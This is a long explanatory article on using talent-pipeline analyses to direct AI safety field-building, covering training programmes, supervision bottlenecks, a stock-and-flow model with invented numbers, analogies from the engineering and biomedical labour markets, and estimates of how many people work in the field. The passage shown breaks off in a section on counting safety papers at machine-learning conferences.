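# Using talent-pipeline analyses to direct AI safety field-building

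## What a talent-pipeline analysis is and who uses it

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Field-building is work meant to increase the number, skill or effectiveness of the people in that field. Examples include teaching a course on AI risk, finding mentors for a fellowship, and running an office that several small research groups share. A talent-pipeline analysis is an attempt to find out where field-building would do the most good. Analysts trace the route from a person's first interest in AI safety to a senior post, and look for where the field loses people or has no room for them.

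The talent pipeline is the sequence of stages from first interest through training, mentored research, and a job to seniority. A bottleneck is the stage or resource whose expansion would raise the pipeline's output much more than expansion elsewhere. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year finish an introductory course, 100 complete a research fellowship, and employers can take on and supervise 40. Doubling the places on the course would bring the fellowships more applicants, but employers would still take on only 40 people, though perhaps slightly better ones. Adding five experienced supervisors, each able to look after four newcomers, would raise that number to 60.

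Real careers are less orderly than this. People join halfway along, leave and come back. The bottleneck can also be money or managers' time rather than a stage.

### From a first course to a senior post

Hana, an invented software engineer who builds payment systems in Leeds, has begun to worry about where AI is heading. She starts with an introductory course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which is free, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, and meets online in small groups. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) BlueDot, a London-based non-profit, designed the course for newcomers and for people with a background in policy, security, operations or engineering who want to put it to a new use.

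Even a single provider's count of the people at this stage can be hard to establish. BlueDot Impact says on the page for a more specialised course, *Technical AI Safety*, that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, but elsewhere on its site it gives a figure of over 5,000 professionals. The figures may differ because the second counts only professionals. A funder calculating a cost per person would still be off by a factor of two if they used the wrong one.

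Hana programs well but has never trained a neural network, so she applies to a technical bootcamp. The ninth round of ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026 in London and has about 30 places. Applicants need Python and some university mathematics, and they take a coding test and have an interview. Participants build a small language model, practise reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), write tests of how models behave, and finish with a week-long project. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, so Hana has to manage without wages for a month.

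Part-time research programmes let people try the work without leaving a job. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a three-month remote project. Its spring 2026 round, from 16 February to 16 May, offered more than 130 projects. Kairos, which runs SPAR, said in January that the next round would probably not be until the autumn. *SPAR (program)*, a directory entry on the AI safety and rationality forum LessWrong, still described the programme as active in September. AI Safety Camp is similar but puts participants into teams. It scheduled its eleventh edition online from January to April 2026 and by June was asking donors to fund a twelfth, so its next round is less secure than the others.

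Full-time fellowships come next. MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, appears most often in these analyses. According to MATS, its autumn 2026 fellowship runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller research groups. Fellows get $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs three-month fellowships in policy work each season and is recruiting for winter 2027. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who want to do something other than traditional research, and in summer 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute proposed some of that track's projects. AI companies also run their own schemes. OpenAI has opened applications for a 2026–2027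 safety fellowship, according to FoxxeLabs' *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026–2027 Opens Applications*, though that is a second-hand report on a minor site.

Then Hana needs a job. Job matching includes public vacancy lists, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, individual advice, and introductions to employers. Fellowships also do much of this matching. Employers told MATS in interviews in late 2025 that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague who had. Hana's mentor writes to a former colleague, and a small research group hires her. Some years later she sets the direction of a project, supervises four junior engineers and mentors fellows herself.

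Her training took about 33 weeks, if she had no gaps between programmes: five for the introductory course, five for the bootcamp, thirteen of part-time research and ten of fellowship. Becoming able to supervise others took years. The pipeline produces senior people at its end, but its earlier stages cannot run without them, so a shortage of supervisors now also slows the supply of supervisors later.

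Few people will take every step. ARENA says its former participants include MATS fellows, which suggests that some people do follow the sequence, but MATS also invites technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Hana's route is also meant for researchers. People who would be better at managing an organisation than at running experiments have had fewer programmes to apply for, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders only this autumn.

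### Who decides what with them

Funders use these analyses to decide which programmes and which stages of the pipeline to fund. The largest funder in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It supports MATS, as do the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. A grantmaker with another million dollars could pay for bootcamp places, fellows' stipends or the salaries of senior researchers who would supervise newcomers. If supervision is the bottleneck, more bootcamp places would mostly increase the number of people waiting for a supervisor.

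Programme directors decide whom to admit, how many, and what to teach them. After its 2024 interviews, MATS decided to weight its admissions towards people who run experiments quickly, because employers were asking for them and they were easier to identify and place. BlueDot Impact published a similar but smaller inquiry, *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*.

Career advisers have to tell individuals whether to change careers. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018) advises people to list the jobs that would relieve a bottleneck, test their fit for them without spending much time or money, and keep a good backup plan. The backup plan matters because people who act on a mistaken analysis bear some of the harm. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter the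 field, and with 7 organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. It reports that the field had spent at least a year calling for more people and that they are now arriving, though their arrival does not show that there are jobs for them.

Much of this analysis comes from organisations that also provide training. MATS describes itself as "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck", and it conducted two of the main sets of interviews on what that bottleneck is. Training programmes are well placed to do this research because they know the employers and can get an hour of their time, but they also have an incentive to conclude that the field needs more training. It is somewhat reassuring that MATS reported a shortage of senior people able to supervise in its 2025 interviews, since that finding does little to promote a programme for newer researchers. Funders still have reason to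 want evidence from someone with less at stake.

### From "talent or money?" to formal interviews

The question is older than most of these programmes. It came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, a 2020 interview by 80,000 Hours, Todd recalled that around 2012 the movement had interested people but very little money. Staff at 80,000 Hours started on about £15,000 a year. Many members therefore planned on "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary.

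By 2015 Todd thought this had become a serious mistake. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he defined a cause as short of a type of talent if adding one paid worker of that type would produce much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the contrast with two invented organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has under $1 million, which only just covers its costs, and has had to turn good applicants away. An extra donation would do little for the first organisation but a great deal for the second.

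AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research in the area, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd inferred that the field was shorter of people than of money. The inference is reasonable but depends on the funder's judgement of quality. With a lower bar and the same proposals, the field would have appeared short of funds.

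He also suggested measuring the imbalance by asking a field's leaders how much money they would give up for a good hire. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research, the lowest answer was around £100,000 a year and two gave figures in the millions. Four answers to a hypothetical question are very weak evidence, and Todd noted many complications, but later analysts kept the basic method of asking employers.

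*Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, summarises an essay by Vipul Naik, a critic of the idea, who suggested that organisations that could not find staff might be paying too little. Part of 80,000 Hours' reply in 2018 was that raising pay to attract one person can mean raising it for everyone. If an employer with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to hire one more person, it spends the equivalent of one original salary on raises for the existing staff and 1.1 on the newcomer, so the hire costs about twice what an employee used to. This explains why employers hesitate to raise pay but does not show that they are right to, and 80,000 Hours agreed that an organisation short of a particular role should seriously consider paying more for it. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* (2018) also criticised the idea, arguing that the balance between money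 and people varied so much between causes that a single answer for the whole movement was of little use.

80,000 Hours conceded much of this in a 2018 correction, which said that fields are usually short of particular skills rather than "talent" in general. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers capable of field-defining work, people able to run small non-profits, researchers who could clarify vague strategic questions, and policy experts with the standing to hold influential government posts. This changes what a shortage means for someone like Hana, because the narrower the profile employers want, the harder they find it to hire and the less likely any given applicant is to fit. A field can therefore badly need people while its employers reject nearly everyone who applies. The correction also pointed out that an organisation may have enough money and candidates but be held back by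 its managers' limited time.

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd wrote that he had wondered for a while whether the number of people was catching up with the money, before large gains on donors' investments shifted the balance again. By then he had stopped treating the choice as one between people and money. According to the summary in EA Forum (2022), he saw the main needs in 2020 as managers who could train people and specialists who could start at once, with coordination a likely next need. *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum post, similarly argues that if a cause needs more people but its organisations cannot absorb them, the bottleneck is management capacity and the way the organisations are set up.

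Nearly all of this early work was argument among people who knew the field, backed by a few surveys. Systematic interviews about AI safety in particular came later. Sam Clarke spoke to a small number of people hiring for policy research, think tanks and AI companies for *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023). MATS's larger study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), was by yams (a forum pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, who thought the field had grown too large for a few individuals to judge its needs by intuition. It reported 31 anonymous interviews, lasting 30 minutes to two hours, with researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others.

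The inquiry began as a test of the common claim that AI safety's main shortage was of research leaders, the people who decide what is worth investigating. yams and colleagues found this "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It held mostly for mid-sized organisations, and even those often needed someone good with people more than someone with deep ideas. Small groups tended to form around a founder who already had plenty of ideas. MATS then widened the inquiry to ask which kinds of people each type of employer wanted, and repeated it with 23 interviews at the end of 2025.

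All of this work involves two questions that need different evidence: what limits the field now, and whether a given programme relieves that limit. The answer to the first can become outdated quickly. In 2018, 80,000 Hours noticed that some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were drawing more good applicants than the employers could tell apart. A list of where a programme's graduates work does not answer the second question. Hana was an able engineer with a strong interest in the subject before any programme admitted her. She might have entered the field anyway, or her employer might have hired someone just as good instead. In either case, MATS could truthfully report one more former fellow in an AI safety job even though the field had gained very little.

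## Modelling the pipeline to find the stage that limits it

An analyst can test a claim about what limits the field by building a stock-and-flow model. A stock is the number of people at one stage at a given moment, such as the junior researchers employed on 1 January. A flow is the number who enter or leave that stage in a year. After writing these down for each stage, the analyst can change one number at a time and see whether the field grows faster.

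The simplest useful version has only two stocks, juniors and seniors. Juniors do research under supervision, and seniors supervise them. A new junior must be qualified and also needs a salary and a supervisor. The number who start in a year is therefore the smallest of three numbers: qualified applicants, new posts that employers have money for, and free supervision places. Juniors already in post take up some of the seniors' time, so:

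free supervision places = (seniors × juniors per senior) − juniors already in post

After some years a junior becomes a senior and can supervise newcomers in turn.

### One year in an invented field

Suppose a field has 100 seniors and 400 juniors. Each senior can supervise 4 juniors, so all the supervised places are full. During the year, 20 juniors become seniors, and 40 juniors and 5 seniors leave the field. Then 300 qualified people apply, and employers have money for 200 new posts.

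The field now has 100 + 20 − 5 = 115 seniors, who can supervise a total of 460 juniors. Of the original juniors, 400 − 20 − 40 = 340 remain, which leaves 120 free places. This is smaller than 200 or 300, so 120 people start. The total is 115 + 340 + 120 = 575, up from 500.

Employers in this field turn away 180 qualified applicants and leave 80 funded posts empty. The field is short of supervisors, but an observer could mistake this for a shortage of jobs by looking only at the rejected applicants, or for a shortage of people by looking only at the vacancies.

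| Change to the example | Free places | New juniors | What limits intake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | Supervision | 575 |
| 600 applicants instead of 300 | 120 | 120 | Supervision | 575 |
| 10 more juniors become seniors | 170 | 170 | Supervision | 625 |
| 5 juniors per senior | 235 | 200 | Money | 655 |
| 10 more promotions and 5 juniors per senior | 295 | 200 | Money | 655 |

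Doubling the number of applicants does not change the total number of people. Ten more promotions add 50 people, because each promotion frees one junior place and creates four more. Hiring an experienced person from another field also adds five people, the new hire and four juniors. If each senior can supervise five juniors instead of four, employers run out of money before they fill all the places. Extra promotions then add nobody unless budgets also rise, so a funder could identify the bottleneck correctly and still spend too much on it.

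### How many juniors one senior can supervise

The ratio of four is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. One estimate for AI safety comes from the comments under the 2024 report by yams and colleagues. A co-author, replying to a reader who thought the report gave too little weight to managers, wrote that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, MATS's name for researchers who run experiments quickly. The co-author credited the manager with about half the team's output, which would make one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. This assumes the organisation can find the extra Iterators and could not have hired them without the manager.

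The invented field reaches 655 people whether each senior can supervise 5 juniors or 10, because in both cases money runs out before supervision does. Supervision becomes the limit below about 4.7 juniors per senior. At 3, the seniors start the year overloaded and have only 5 free places by the end of it. Raising the ratio from 3 to 4 multiplies the intake by 24. The intake is this sensitive because it is a small difference between two large numbers, the supervision places and the juniors who already fill most of them. An analyst who doesn't know whether the true ratio is 3 or 5 therefore can't tell whether the field needs more supervisors or more money for salaries.

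The estimate of 5 to 10 is also about managers, but newcomers to research also need someone to tell them which experiments are worth doing, and a person who runs a team of ten well may not be able to do that. The same co-author summarised what many interviewees wanted as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers (people who manage, communicate and coordinate) to manage them, and one or two Connectors (people who originate research directions). That comes to 5 Iterators per manager but 25 to 50 per Connector, so a better model would count managers and research leads separately, each with its own ratio. The evidence for both ratios is thin, because they are one person's impression of a set of interviews, without records of how large teams were or how well they did.

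### What happens after the first year

Suppose the yearly rates in the example stay the same: 5% of juniors become seniors, 10% of juniors leave, and 5% of seniors leave. As long as supervision is the limit, the whole field then grows at a constant rate:

yearly growth = (juniors per senior × promotion rate) − rate at which seniors leave

Here that is 4 × 5% − 5% = 15%. The formula does not include the number of applicants. Intake grows at the same rate, from 120 to 138, 159 and 183, and would reach 210 in the fifth year. If employers can still fund only 200 new posts a year, funding then becomes the limit. A programme that took five years to produce supervisors would deliver them just as the shortage ended.

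Intake also varies much more than the total. If funders froze the number of junior posts at 400, employers would need only 60 newcomers, to replace the 20 juniors who became seniors and the 40 who left. Intake would fall by half even though nobody lost their job. In *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012) applied simple year-by-year equations of this kind to American university research and found that an apparently modest change in funding could have dramatic effects on researchers and graduate students.

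The growth formula's timing is too optimistic because it assumes that the same share of juniors become seniors every year, however recently they arrived. If a junior needs five years' experience to become a senior, an extra recruit takes up a supervision place for five years before supervising anyone.

### Delay and overshoot

Economists have studied such delays in other professions. Freeman (1976) studied American engineers in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, and the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains his argument. Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. Universities need about four years to train more, so salaries rise and employers complain of a shortage. The high salaries attract students, but when those students graduate four years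 later, salaries fall and people start to talk of a glut. Enrolment then drops, and another, smaller cycle may follow. On a graph of supply and demand, these cycles look like a cobweb.

In Freeman's equations, a large graduating class lowers starting salaries, which reduces first-year enrolment. Syverson's *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988) repeated the analysis and extended it to 1986. First-year enrolment fell to about 30,000 after 1948, rose to 80,000 during the 1950s, dipped and recovered in the 1960s, slumped in the early 1970s, and peaked at a record level in 1982. But Syverson pointed out that a glut need not follow a shortage if demand grows fast enough to absorb each larger class. A rush of people into AI safety could likewise turn out well or badly, depending on what happens to budgets while they train.

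Economists disagree about how short-sighted students are. The economist George Borjas wrote in a textbook that students systematically misjudge their future earnings. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* followed him and advised readers to look at average pay over many years. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead fitted the American data reasonably well. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of their work, explains that students who see many others already enrolled expect a crowded market and stay away, so the swings are milder than in a cobweb model.

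Ryoo and Rosen concluded that subsidies to build up talent ahead of demand are misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it. Much of AI safety field-building is a subsidy of this kind. Funders may not be able to predict what research the field will need in five years, but a large funder knows its own spending plans better than an engineer considering the field can. It could reduce the risk of a glut by publishing those plans.

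American biomedical research also resembles AI safety in that the same funders pay for training and for many of the jobs. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion by 2004. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) examines how this affected the supply of researchers. Doctorates could take six years or more, so a wave of new graduates reached the job market just as funding stagnated. From 2006 the number of new doctorates generally exceeded the growth in related jobs.

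Enrolment rose by about 3.4% for each 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages, but it tracked the supply of NIH-funded student places even more closely. Each additional place brought in about one additional student that same year. Funders can evidently fill the training places they pay for, whether or not there will be jobs afterwards. Several AI safety fellowships also pay stipends, so a full cohort is weak evidence that the next stage has room for its members.

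How far these cases apply depends on the stage. Hana's training took about 33 weeks, so the supply of juniors can respond to new vacancies within a year, and a surplus could shrink nearly as fast once people heard about it. Supervisors take years to develop, so a shortage of them, or a later surplus, could outlast several rounds of fellowships.

### How many successors each senior trains

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, asked what happens in a profession when the number of senior posts doesn't grow. They borrowed the "reproductive number" from epidemiology, where it means how many people one patient infects, and used it for how many new PhD graduates each professor trains over a career. In American engineering the figure was 7.8. Each professor vacates only one post, so in a steady state only 1 in 7.8 graduates, or 12.8%,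 can get an academic position in the country.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, updated the figure. They divided each year's new doctorates by the number of professors and multiplied the result by a career length of 20 years. The figure averaged 8.1 from 2006 to 2021. A graduate's estimated chance of a permanent-track post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11.3% and 12%. For biomedical fields, Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014), in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, estimated one such post for every 6.3 graduates.

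The same calculation works for the invented field. If 5% of seniors leave each year, the average senior stays for 20 years. Each senior supervises 4 juniors at a time, and 5% of those juniors become seniors each year, which makes 0.2 new seniors a year, or 4 over a career. A growing field needs these new seniors. If the number of senior posts stopped growing, only 5 would open each year for the 20 juniors ready to fill them. Someone planning a pipeline should therefore ask what the people now entering it will do if growth stops. The one-year model does not cover this.

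A high reproductive number does not by itself prove that there are too many trainees. As Discover magazine objected, Larson and colleagues' calculation assumes that every graduate wants to be a professor. They acknowledged that some do not but did not estimate how many, so the figure alone doesn't show how many graduates would be too many. In AI safety, too, some juniors who never become research supervisors will do useful work in government or elsewhere. The number also depends on where one draws a field's boundaries. Roy and colleagues obtained 17.3 for environmental engineering alone but 6.3 after combining it with civil engineering, which they did because some universities report the two together.

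### Where the smallest number misleads

In the one-year model, an applicant beyond the limit adds no value, but real employers can work around a limit. The National Academies' chapter describes employers who rewrite job descriptions, give technicians some of the scientists' tasks, or buy software instead of hiring. In the discussion of MATS's 2024 report, the co-author predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements for managers if a lack of them badly held the company back. Google DeepMind had already done something similar by having both people managers and research leads, so that one person did not need both sets of skills.

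Workers also bypass the usual route into a profession. *The Engineering Labor Market* (Kuehn and Salzman, 2018) reports that in 2013 only 38% of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers, while between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had degrees in something else. A model that counted only engineering graduates would have included many people who worked in other jobs and missed many working engineers.

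AI tools may change the ratio of juniors to seniors. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that experienced engineers used AI coding tools far more effectively than juniors, who often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. A senior with good tools might then get more done with two juniors than with four, and the headcount in the model would no longer predict the field's output well.

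The quality of supervision and of hires also varies. MATS's interviewees said supervision got worse when a senior took on too many people, which suggests that quality declines gradually and that there is no fixed limit on how many people a senior can supervise. Employers short of good candidates may accept weaker ones, and these hires may need more managerial oversight, according to the National Academies' chapter. In a field already short of supervisors, that would make the shortage worse.

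For the same reason, more applicants can help even when supervision is the limit. With 300 applicants for 120 places, employers take the best 40%. With 600, they take the best 20%, if the newcomers are as able as the existing applicants and employers can tell who is good. If this raised the promotion rate from 5% to 6% a year, the field's growth would rise from 15% to 19%. A recruitment campaign could therefore increase growth later even if it added nobody in its first year. The NIH's experience suggests some caution. Blume-Kohout and Clack thought the extra students brought in by new funding were more likely to drop out unless the pool of strong applicants also grew.

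Founders are hard to fit into the model because they create posts. Another reader of the 2024 report remarked that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The co-author answered that the report had deliberately said little about the people needed to start new organisations. In the model, a senior who leaves to found a group takes four supervision places with them, so the field gains places only if the founder supervises more people than before or brings in other seniors from outside the field. A founder who attracts a new donor increases the number of funded posts, which helps if money is the limit.

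The model also counts every researcher as equally useful, whatever they work on. A reader of the 2024 report doubted this. If 100 people already work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), they have probably done most of the easy and valuable work, so the next recruit will add less. Suppose output in a research direction grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. Going from 100 people to 200 would then raise output by only 41%, while putting the second hundred into an equally promising new direction would double the total. Such a field would gain more from someone able to open a new direction than from another supervisor in the old one.

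The co-author accepted that returns diminish but thought the field was a long way from the point where this mattered. Interviewees worked on many agendas, and each could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had the managers and, to a lesser extent, the money. The co-author would have raised the reader's figure of 100 by "a few" orders of magnitude, which implies at least 10,000 people. The co-author also thought the mix of people mattered, and that five Iterators, an Amplifier and a Connector would achieve more together than 30 Iterators. These are informed guesses, based largely on how many staff research leads said they could use. A lead can have a long list of experiments waiting even if the best ones are already done. Settling the matter would require comparing what large and small teams working on the same agenda have found.

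## Counting the people already in the field

The invented field began with 100 seniors and 400 juniors, but for the real field even the total is uncertain. The best-documented estimates come from Stephen McAleese, who in 2022 put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) puts the total at about 1,100 FTEs, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

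### From a definition to a total

To produce a headcount, the analyst decides who belongs to the field, lists the organisations where those people work, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, and fits a trend to the yearly totals.

McAleese included organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it through research, governance or advocacy. He found them with web searches and an AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, and had some data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. He then looked at each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and its publications, and wrote down a figure he called "an intuitive guess".

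The technical table lists 69 organisations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still open in 2025. An uncorrected version listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs and 40 FTEs, and gave the two totals as 645 and 620. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced both rows with a single row of 30 FTEs. The non-technical table lists 45 organisations with 489 FTEs, slightly fewer than the 49 organisations and 500 FTEs in his text.

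These slips matter less than the guesses for the largest employers. Six organisations account for 210 of the 604 technical FTEs: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). The technical table also includes 20 FTEs at MATS and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes, although much of what these programmes do is train researchers or give them somewhere to work. An analyst comparing the numbers of researchers and field-builders would have to reclassify these 30 FTEs as field-builders.

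### One list, several growth rates

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical totals for 2010 to 2025 and got growth of 21% a year, while his two separate estimates, 300 and 600, imply 26%. For non-technical staff, his fitted trend gives about 30% a year, but going from 100 to 500 in three years requires 71%. The non-technical trend is a straight line, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets larger, and no single rate describes it well.

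A more basic weakness of the fitted trends is that McAleese did not observe staff numbers for most of the earlier years. He assumed that every organisation had its current number of staff from the day it opened. Google DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, its first year. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the reconstruction, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

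Under this assumption the field can grow only when new organisations open, because growth inside existing ones is invisible. In his 2022 post McAleese had used a different rule, which started each organisation with one person and added staff steadily up to its current size. Applying both rules to the 2025 tables shows how much depends on the choice. (The two totals of 158 are a coincidence.)

| Method | Technical growth per year | Non-technical growth per year |
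|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates made in 2022 and 2025 | 26% (300 to 600) | 71% (100 to 500) |
| McAleese's trends fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% | about 30% |
| 2025 tables, present size since founding | 16% (386 to 604) | 18% (294 to 489) |
| 2025 tables, steady growth from one person | 56% (158 to 604) | 46% (158 to 489) |

Neither rule is realistic, because some organisations hire most of their staff in the first two years and then stay the same size, while others keep growing. But a range of 16% to 56% from a single list is too wide for most uses of a growth rate. One reader worried that technical safety was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable, which they estimated was growing 30–40% a year. The first rule supports that worry and the second contradicts it.

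The same problem affects the test of McAleese's earlier forecast. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which is 22% below the 620 he first counted and 20% below the corrected 604. The field may have grown faster than he expected, but an unknown part of the difference comes from a better search, because he had also found more organisations by then, including some that already existed in 2022.

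Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between the two posts, with the technical figure for 2016 going from under 50 to over 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the present count may be too low by 50–100%, which would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200. For 2016, though, the change of rule explains the increase better. Applying the old rule to the new table gives only about 35 people for that year, so the increase is not evidence that he had overlooked anyone.

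The most reliable way to measure growth would be to ask each organisation how many people it employed on the same date each year. If that isn't possible, an analyst who extends the list should recount the earlier years with the same list and rule before comparing totals. Even a sound growth rate would not show whether training programmes had caused the growth.

### Who is missing and who should not be there

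A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety, and that many academics study it full time without using the label or belonging to a group that does. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who calls themselves a language-model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. That person would not appear in his tables, though strictly they should count as about half an FTE.

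The same critic said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. The technical table has one research group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, and the non-technical table has a few Chinese organisations. American university centres for "responsible AI" were also absent, though whether they belong depends on how the field is defined. The figures for listed organisations can also be very inaccurate. The table gives the critic's own centre 10 FTEs, but the critic estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs.

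Some estimates are also too high. The non-technical table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 25 FTEs. A staff member wrote that the centre covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. That would reduce the 25 to about 6. The same person expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

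The critic from Berkeley expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. That seems likely for technical research, since every specific correction readers offered, apart from the duplicate row, would raise the count. It is much less clear for non-technical work, because a few broad institutes and government offices make up a large part of the total. The European AI Office alone accounts for 50 of the 489.

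Existing measures of the AI workforce also often combine roles that require quite different skills, according to *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a paper by CSET, a Georgetown University policy research group. The paper separates out the jobs in AI development. A count of AI safety workers would benefit from a similar division, because an interpretability researcher and a campaigner can't fill each other's posts.

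Another way to define the field is by how researchers describe themselves. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who had tagged their Google Scholar profiles with "AI governance", and by 2025 there were more than 300. This method takes little work and includes academics whom a list of organisations would miss. But researchers can add a tag without changing what they work on, so some of the rise may reflect the popularity of the term.

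### What the AI companies disclose

The largest safety teams that outsiders cannot count are probably at AI companies. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, based partly on their research agendas and publications. He left out xAI. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and another was surprised that the figures for Google DeepMind and Anthropic were so low.

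A newer count is much larger. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. The firm identified 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

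McAleese's tables list 105 FTEs at the same four companies, 85 technical and 20 non-technical. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai also used a much wider definition. It included people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and people who report bugs for a reward. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total for the whole field from about 1,100 to almost 1,400.

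OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but declined to supply better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, and a definition that covers everyone whose work makes a model safer could include much of the company.

In a survey published in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked seven companies how many full-time equivalent technical staff worked on each of their safety teams. Only xAI gave numbers, reporting three people on one team and one on another. OpenAI said it had several teams but gave no staff numbers, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI called the matter confidential. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not return the survey. In 2026 five of nine companies took part, as Axios'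 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, but xAI was not among them.

Publications are a poor substitute for staff numbers. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind were about safety. Safety's share appeared to fall steadily at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. A more serious objection was that companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. If a company keeps most of that work secret but publishes its safety research, safety's share of its publications will be much higher than its share of the staff.

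### Counting papers instead

Academic conferences publish everything they accept, so counting their papers avoids the problem of secrecy and includes people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2%. The 2026 data exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

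| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The team had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sort each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes were safety (risks from the most advanced systems and from AI that pursues the wrong goals); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

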